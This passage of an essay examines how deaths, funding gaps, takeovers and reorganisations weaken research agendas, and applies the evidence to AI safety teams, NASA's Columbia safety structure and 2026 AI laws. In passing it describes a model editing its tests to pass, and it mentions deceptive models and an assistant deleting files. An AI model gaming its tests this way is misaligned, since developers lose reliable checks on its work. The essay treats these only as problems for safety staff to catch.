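This is the best evidence that losing a leader can help research. A dominant researcher may hold a field to assumptions that others would like to question, and the same could be true of the head of a safety team. But the newcomers brought their own methods and sources to the subject rather than continuing the old agenda, so the subject did well while the dead scientist's own approach attracted less work.

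Outsiders could also apply for NIH grants in these subfields. The number of grants, like the number of articles, fell for collaborators and rose for outsiders. After a company disbands a safety team, nobody can take over work that needs the company's unreleased models without its permission. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that depend on huge teams and very expensive equipment, such as particle physics. Research on the largest AI models resembles those fields more than it resembles the work of the small biology laboratories they studied.

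### Scientists and buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the damage to German research from losing scientists with the damage from losing buildings. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, and within a few years Allied bombs destroyed research buildings.

Losing 10 percent of the scientists to dismissal reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of the buildings and equipment to bombing reduced it by 0.05. If the standard deviation, or typical variation in output, were 50 papers, that would mean 10 fewer papers after the dismissals and 2.5 fewer after the bombing. Output eventually recovered from the bombing, but the damage from the dismissals persisted. Dismissing leading scientists did far more harm than dismissing others, because leading scientists attract other good researchers.

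An earlier study by Waldinger, which Jaravel and colleagues cite, found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. These figures are close to the 15 percent for American inventors, even though most of the dismissed scientists were still alive. But many had gone abroad, and working together across borders was much harder in the 1930s.

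The war in Ukraine provides a recent comparison. *War and Science in Ukraine* reports that 22 percent of the country's top universities have suffered physical destruction, but that the loss of people seems to explain most of the fall in research output. It also concludes from earlier research that countries can replace lost equipment more easily than lost scientists.

These results suggest that a company trying to preserve an agenda should worry more about its people than its tools. Computing power may be a temporary exception. German scientists in the 1930s could do a lot of research with modest equipment, but an alignment researcher cannot run a large experiment without enough chips. The company can restore the chips quickly if it still wants the experiment.

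### When the money arrives late

The NIH's most common research grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, after which the scientist in charge can apply to renew it. Even when the NIH renews a grant, the money sometimes arrives late because Congress has not passed a budget or the first renewal application failed. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied how these delays affect laboratory staff, looking only at grants that the NIH eventually renewed.

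About a fifth of these grants had a gap of more than 30 days, and half of the gaps were shorter than three months. The researchers used university payrolls to identify the people in each laboratory, then followed them through tax records. They found 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that relied on a single R01, and another 13,500 in 1,200 laboratories that had more than one.

In the single-grant laboratories, a gap raised the chance that a person would stop working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of about 40 percent. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of the people who stopped seem to have left the country, and most published less than before. Professors, who mostly had long-term contracts, kept their jobs.

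In laboratories with several grants, a gap in funding had no measurable effect on anyone's employment, because the scientist in charge could pay staff from another grant until the money came. In other laboratories, short gaps did as much harm as long ones, which suggests that universities were not covering even a month or two of salaries.

Tham and colleagues also interviewed six laboratory heads. One said a technician worried about the funding had already taken another job by the time the money arrived. Another said a union contract required giving staff six months' warning if the next grant was not yet certain. People can therefore leave a laboratory even if its funding never lapses. The study did not count these departures as an effect of delays, so it probably understates the total harm from uncertain funding.

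Much larger interruptions followed in 2025. The NIH terminated 2,291 grants and froze another 1,534 between February and August, according to a PNAS study described in CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*. The cuts disproportionately affected women and early-career researchers. The Trump administration froze $2.2 billion in NIH grants at Harvard alone, according to Science News' *Funding chaos may unravel decades of biomedical research*.

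It is too early to know how many of these researchers will leave science, but replacement money has not always solved the problem. KFF Health News' *NIH Grant Disruptions Slow Down Breast Cancer Research* reports that laboratory head Joan Brugge raised enough from foundations and donors to reinstate two positions for at least a year, but that job applicants were still wary.

### Drug projects after a takeover

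A new owner can also stop research on purpose. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, examined whether drug companies buy smaller firms to shut down products that would compete with their own. Their data covered more than 35,000 American drug projects over 21 years, according to Smith School of Business' *Killer Acquisitions*.

An invented example shows why a large company might do this. Suppose its existing drug earns $100 million. A small firm has a new drug that would cost $30 million to develop and earn $80 million, $60 million of it by taking patients from the old one. The project is worth $50 million to the small firm. The large company would lose $60 million if the new drug reached the market, so it can profitably pay, say, $55 million for the firm.

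Once the company owns the project, finishing the new drug would bring in $80 million but cost $30 million in development and $60 million in lost earnings from the old drug. The company is $10 million better off dropping it. Patients lose a treatment that would have been worth developing under its first owner.

To identify competing drugs, Cunningham and colleagues counted two drugs as overlapping if they treat the same type of illness and work in the same biological way, according to Economists Incorporated's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. Two antidepressants that act on different brain chemicals would not count, although doctors might choose between them.

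Buyers were less likely to continue developing a project if it overlapped with their own products. The difference was greatest when the buyer had few competitors or many years left on its patents, and so had the most to lose. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were made to stop a competing project.

Only a small share of the takeovers in the sample were attempts to suppress a rival. Any takeover can also disrupt research by accident, but that alone would not explain why the overlapping projects did worse. The comparison is still indirect evidence of motive, because a buyer may honestly conclude that it does not need two similar drugs.

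A safety team's findings can delay a launch, even though the team has no product that competes with its employer's. The company bears the cost of the delay while much of the benefit goes to other people, so executives may undervalue the research even if they don't intend to suppress it.

### Can people forget how to make a nuclear weapon?

Know-how is harder to count than patents or jobs, so the evidence about it comes mostly from case histories. The boldest claim is about nuclear weapons. Fifty years after Hiroshima, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the world could lose the practical skills needed to build one if people stopped designing and testing weapons, because so much of the craft is tacit knowledge. Many people assume, to the contrary, that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

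An American experiment in the 1960s seems to count against this. The Livermore weapons laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how they succeeded. If three beginners could do it then, a country that had disarmed could presumably design one again.

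But the three only designed a bomb, so they did not have to make the explosive material, machine the parts or find out why a first attempt had failed. They also already knew that a bomb was possible, which the original designers had not known. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the ideas would survive, but only weak evidence that the practical skills needed to build a bomb would.

Another objection to MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim is that Britain, the Soviet Union, France, China and India all learned to make nuclear weapons after the United States did. A determined government can evidently acquire the skills, with or without help from people who already have them. The claim is more convincing as one about delay and cost than about permanent loss.

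The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Ford, who concedes that the writer Jonathan Schell may be right that nobody can erase nuclear knowledge. Ford adds that a country may still find it "terribly hard to re-learn" what it could once do. Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States forgot how to make, is evidence for this, as is the effort it took to revive molten-salt reactors.

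A safety team's know-how would probably be easier to recover than a weapon designer's, because researchers can test an idea about a language model in days and without a factory.

### From deaths and grants to reassigned staff

When a company reassigns a safety team, its members still work there, often in the same building, so their output should fall by less than after a death. A successor can ask them why an experiment failed, and they can keep working together if their new managers allow it. Jaravel and colleagues found that such ties can extend across organisations. They examined teams that had applied for a patent in 2002, looking at the members' other patents from the surrounding years. Of the other patents owned by a different organisation, 22 percent also named another member of the team.

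However, staying in the same building may help less than it seems. In the first study by Azoulay and colleagues, collaborators at the dead scientist's own institution fared about the same as those elsewhere, while people who worked on the same subjects did worst. That result is hard to interpret, because the institution may have done something to make up for the loss. But it suggests that people benefited from each other mainly because they shared a subject. Two safety researchers who now work on different products no longer share one, even if they sit near each other.

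Sudden deaths are useful to economists because they are unrelated to how well the research was going. But managers choose which teams to break up, and they may pick one whose work has stalled or whose leader has annoyed them. A study of disbanded teams would therefore have to separate the effect of disbanding from the reasons for it. Safety teams at AI companies are also few, and the companies do not publish the staff records needed to follow their members as Tham and colleagues followed laboratory staff.

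People whose team is disbanded often have a reason that bereaved colleagues lack to think their employer has lost interest in their questions. Some will stop raising those questions even if they have time to work on them. They may also lose the kind of personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to be heard. The studies of deaths and grants do not measure this loss of mandate, so a reorganisation could damage an agenda more than the figures for output suggest.

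The grant results apply in part to safety teams. A team with one employer resembles a laboratory with one grant, because nobody else will pay its staff if the employer stops funding the work. Reassigned staff keep their salaries, so fewer of them should leave than after a gap in funding. But a quarter of the Spokane mining researchers left while on full pay, and AI researchers tend to have more tempting job offers. In both the grant study and Spokane, many of those who left were young researchers, who would have continued the work longest.

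The drug takeovers most closely resemble a company's decision to drop a safety agenda, because the owner stops the work even though the people and money are still available. Cunningham and colleagues could track the stopped projects through patents and clinical trials, but a question that a safety team had only begun to study leaves no such records.

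## Separate teams, embedded researchers and other ways to protect an agenda

An employer can limit its own freedom to stop a line of research. It can do this by choosing where safety staff work, who pays them and whom they can appeal to, and by making promises that would be embarrassing or illegal to break. At AI companies, much of the argument is over whether to embed safety researchers in the teams that build models or give them their own team. NASA has tried both, and investigators examined the results closely after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

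### The case for embedding

Embedded researchers see a model while engineers can still change it easily. Suppose a company plans to reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests. A safety researcher at the planning meeting can point out that the model might edit the tests, and the engineers can lock the files the same day. A researcher in a separate team might find the problem months later in the finished model, when fixing it would require repeating some of the training and delaying the launch. OpenAI made much the same argument when it merged its safety and research work in July 2026.

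Findings also reach products more easily when the researchers already work with the engineers. According to employees, Microsoft's separate ethics team could not get managers to adopt its main proposals for an image generator. A central team can also encourage other employees to think safety isn't their job.

Embedding might make safety work harder to abolish, since a company would have to remove specialists from a dozen teams instead of closing one. But those specialists could move to other work one at a time, without any decision that outsiders or colleagues would notice.

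### The case for a separate team

Product managers have little reason to fund some safety research. For example, studying how to supervise a model whose work people cannot judge will not improve the model a company plans to launch in March. Suppose an embedded researcher spends every Monday on that question, but her manager rates her on whether the March model refuses dangerous requests. When the launch falls behind schedule, she spends her Mondays on the March model instead. If her former teammates do the same, the research ends without anyone deciding to end it.

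A separate team gives such questions a budget and a leader whose success depends on answering them. Its members can compare failed experiments and combine findings from different products. They can also object to a launch without going through the person responsible for launching on time.

Both arguments are plausible, and AI companies have published little evidence to decide between them. NASA's experience is older and better documented, although its safety staff mostly assessed risks and did less long-term research.

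### NASA's safety staff before Columbia

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

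At the Kennedy Space Center, which prepared shuttles for launch, NASA had placed safety staff inside the directorate that did the work. The board thought this made them more dependent on the shuttle programme and more likely to become too "familiar" with the people they were checking. The Johnson Space Center had a central safety organisation, but the shuttle programme bought its services. One division chief there represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at important reviews, so he had to independently assess his own work.

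The safety staff in the meetings about Columbia were "largely silent". They had a separate safety office, but the board blamed their silence on a lack of money and technical capability independent of the programme. They could either approve the engineers' analyses without much scrutiny or argue in a committee against people who almost always had more information.

The board also found that system safety engineers, who study how the parts of a vehicle can fail together, worked apart from mainstream engineers and had too little influence on design. This finding supports embedding. NASA therefore had some of the disadvantages of both separate and embedded teams.

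NASA had also been warned repeatedly. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but the programmes those offices oversaw still funded them. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority. In 1990 congressional auditors warned that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA still had not centralised the funding when Columbia was lost.

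A recent reorganisation had also weakened the analysis of the foam. Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had long used a computer model called Crater to estimate damage from debris. Boeing moved this work to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003.

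Access to former specialists is of limited use if their successors do not realise they need advice. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from the old team in Huntington Beach. The foam that struck the shuttle was 400 times larger than the objects the Crater model was designed for. The board thought the old team might have warned against using Crater, but neither the engineers nor their managers asked it for help.

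The engineers assessing the damage also wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence most likely to show it. The board argued that an organisation doing something dangerous should have to prove that the activity is safe. AI safety staff can face a similar problem if managers control access to a model and demand proof of harm before delaying its release.

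### The engineering centre NASA built afterwards

The board compared NASA with three organisations that had good safety records, including the US Navy's reactor programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The programme's engineers set the technical requirements and are responsible for safety, and managers concerned with cost and schedule cannot overrule them on their own. The programme also records its reasons for every requirement and keeps its director for at least eight years, which helps preserve both the rules and the judgment behind them.

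The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. About 3% of the launches it checked failed, compared with about 15% of commercial launches. These figures don't show how much independence helped, because military and commercial launches differ in other ways and the board had picked organisations already known for their success.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with money from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive technical standards. The board also wanted headquarters to have direct control of the shuttle's safety staff, with a separate budget.

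Later in 2003 NASA set up its Engineering and Safety Center. Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) pointed out that this was not the authority the board had asked for. But according to NASA, the chief engineer's office funds the center, so it does not depend on the programmes it examines. In 2004 it had a budget of $45 million and was receiving 200 requests for help a year. At least two of the early requests came from anonymous tipsters.

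The centre brings together specialists from across NASA and elsewhere to study a problem. If they disagree with a programme, they can take their case to the chief engineer and then to the head of the agency. In NASA's *A Look Back*, a collection of memories from the centre's first 15 years, one of the centre's original members explains that it does not have "the final say". Its job is to make sure the people who decide know the risks. The centre had completed more than 850 assessments by then.

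The centre's early difficulties support some of the arguments for embedding. Programmes did not want to lend it their best people, even temporarily, and shuttle staff doubted that an outsider could understand their systems in time to help. The centre gained their trust when one of its specialists quickly gave them useful answers. Former members who had moved to other NASA jobs also began bringing it problems. Its director said the centre had learned to work more closely with programmes, which made them more likely to follow its advice. These accounts come from insiders and were published by NASA, but they describe enough of the difficulties to be credible.

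Because the centre had its own money, it could also spend years on research that mattered to several programmes but might not have had an obvious owner. For example, a thin-walled cylinder, such as the body of a rocket, can buckle under less weight than theory predicts, so engineers reduce the theoretical limit by a safety factor. The centre led work to update the factors NASA was still using from the Apollo programme, and the designers of NASA's new Moon rocket used the results to make it lighter.

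An independent engineering centre has not freed NASA from pressure to keep a programme going. After problems with Boeing's Starliner capsule, two astronauts who had flown in it to the International Space Station in 2024 had to return in another company's spacecraft. An inquiry completed in November 2025 found "leadership missteps" and "cultural breakdowns", according to NASA. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that one cause was NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry crews, which had affected how it judged the risks. These findings are a reason not to expect too much from any one safety group, though they are not a verdict on the engineering centre.

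The centre was still producing independent assessments in 2025, but its parent agency is shrinking. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest workforce since 1960, and that NASA's safety advisers fear the agency is losing the technical oversight it needs. A separate budget line can protect a group from programme managers, but not from cuts to the whole organisation.

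### Mixed designs

NASA's experience suggests that who pays safety staff, and whom they can appeal to, matters more than which office they work in. A company can therefore combine separate teams with embedded researchers, though the best combination differs between assessment and research.

People who assess a model need to work near its developers to know what has changed and which weaknesses to look for. But the product team should not set their budget or decide their promotions, and they need a way to take a disagreement past the manager responsible for the launch. In 2002, a NASA task force proposed a stronger form of independence, in which three parties, including an independent safety group, would each hold a "key" to certify a shuttle for flight. The Columbia board did not consider this a perfect solution, but it agreed that a safety group should be able to stop a launch. The equivalent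 at an AI company would be to require the safety group's signature on a release, along with those of the research and product heads.

A temporary group like those at NASA's engineering centre also suits assessment, because the job ends when the group has answered the question. It suits a research agenda less well. If a company assembled six people to study deception for three months, they would return to their old teams just as they were beginning to develop shared judgment.

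For long-term research, a small permanent team could keep the research questions and a multi-year budget while its members take turns working in product teams. The Navy's reactor programme does something similar by regularly moving headquarters staff into the field. A team of eight, for example, could send two researchers at a time to spend six months helping to train the company's next model. They would return with knowledge of current models and colleagues they could call. The team would have to be large enough to continue its work while they were away, and managers would have to let them come back.

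Full embedding makes more sense when a safety question is also a product question, such as how to stop a coding assistant from deleting files. Engineers need the answer before launch, and users will complain if the engineers get it wrong. Full embedding makes the least sense for research on models that do not exist yet, because those models have no product team to join.

### Protections a company can offer

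Even a good team structure is easy to change, so companies have offered other protections. Some preserve money or tools, and others give staff a better chance of being heard.

| Protection | What it covers | Who can enforce it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of money or computing power | Resources for a stated purpose | Usually only the company | Poor at OpenAI, according to former staff; the company says it kept its promise |
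| Published research plan | The questions and their order | Nobody, though outsiders can check progress | Companies change plans freely, sometimes with an explanation |
| Open code and data | Work already released | Users, who can keep their copies | Good, if somebody maintains the code |
| Grants to outside groups | Researchers' time for a fixed period | The funder and the recipient, under their agreement | Good until the money runs out |
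| Board committee with power over releases | Decisions about particular models | The board, and regulators if the company has made commitments to them | Hard to judge, because companies seldom say who made a decision |
| Protection for staff who speak out | Certain reports by certain employees | Employees and courts | Too new in AI to judge |

A company could avoid most of a dispute like the one over OpenAI's 20 percent pledge by promising a named team a certain amount of computing time each quarter and letting an auditor publish how much the team received. The promise would also need a rule for what happens if the team disbands. For example, the company could give the remaining computing time to whoever takes up the team's research questions, inside or outside the company.

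A published plan commits a company to less, but it lets outsiders notice when the company drops a research question. Outsiders can still use the 2023 Superalignment plan this way, although the team that wrote it has disbanded. Plans are most useful when companies update them and explain the changes, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did when they lowered the priority of their original interpretability questions.

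Open code is the hardest of these protections to reverse, because a company cannot take back the copies other people have downloaded. Frank McSherry could rebuild Naiad after Microsoft closed his laboratory partly because its code and papers were public. But publication protects only work already done and does not give outsiders access to the company's next model.

Grants can support new work, and they spread knowledge to people whom the company cannot reassign in a reorganisation. They work best when the company gives money to an independent fund over several years and agrees on the research questions in advance. OpenAI's Superalignment team gave its grants in a single round.

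Board committees have more power, but over different decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained the authority to delay releases in September 2024. A year later, OpenAI made commitments about the committee's powers to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied before the company could restructure. This makes the committee harder to abolish than an ordinary team. However, its authority over releases does not oblige anyone to study how to supervise future models.

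A committee can also act only on the warnings it receives. During Columbia's flight, engineers exchanged worried emails about the foam, but those emails never reached the managers running the mission. Directors who hear only from executives could miss a warning in the same way, so safety staff need to be able to contact the committee directly.

Whistleblower protection matters most when the other channels fail. A new California law forbids large AI developers to punish employees for reporting serious dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate, and they can sue if the company retaliates.

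Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the law might not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, even if his account of his dismissal from OpenAI is right. The law protects warnings about danger, but a complaint that a company has dropped a promising line of research may not legally count as one.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The Californian law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first American state law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. Large developers must write, carry out and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to CalMatters. They must also publish reports on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties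 of up to $1 million per violation.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the law also requires internal governance systems. A company must explain how it ensures that staff follow its framework, but it can decide who does this work and how to organise them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose framework names a safety team might therefore have to explain disbanding it, while one whose framework describes only tests and thresholds could probably disband the team without disclosing it, as long as someone still ran the tests.

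SB 53 sets up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support safe and equitable AI research, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This could eventually help university researchers who cannot afford enough chips. The law does not give them access to companies' unreleased models or require companies to continue any research. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law's regime "foundational but limited" and questions whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risks.

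New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, a first for an American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal that a company no longer has the staff to follow its framework, but none of these requirements makes a company pursue a research agenda.

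The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to protecting a team. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed it on September 29, 2026. Under its four layers, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

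*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed to. By December 31, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

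Under the accord, the team assesses controls and makes sure the company fixes any faults. A company with existing safety staff could probably meet the deadline by giving some of them a new title. The published commitments include no minimum size or budget for the team, and no research questions. The team's most useful feature may be its route to the board, which resembles the one NASA's engineering centre can use to take a dispute past a programme manager.

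The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord allows for turning the measures into law later. Until then, a company that disbanded its team in February 2027 would face bad publicity and perhaps anger from the White House, but no fine under the accord.

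Congress went further with nuclear power in 1974, when it created a named research office inside the new regulator. Neither the accord nor any of the three state laws does this for AI safety. They may still help some research indirectly, because auditors will ask how a company knows that its monitoring catches deceptive behaviour by a model, and the company will need researchers who can answer. Reactor licensing created a similar demand for research on emergency cooling. But demand from auditors will favour work on monitoring and testing current models, and a company could pass every audit without studying how to supervise models it has not yet built.
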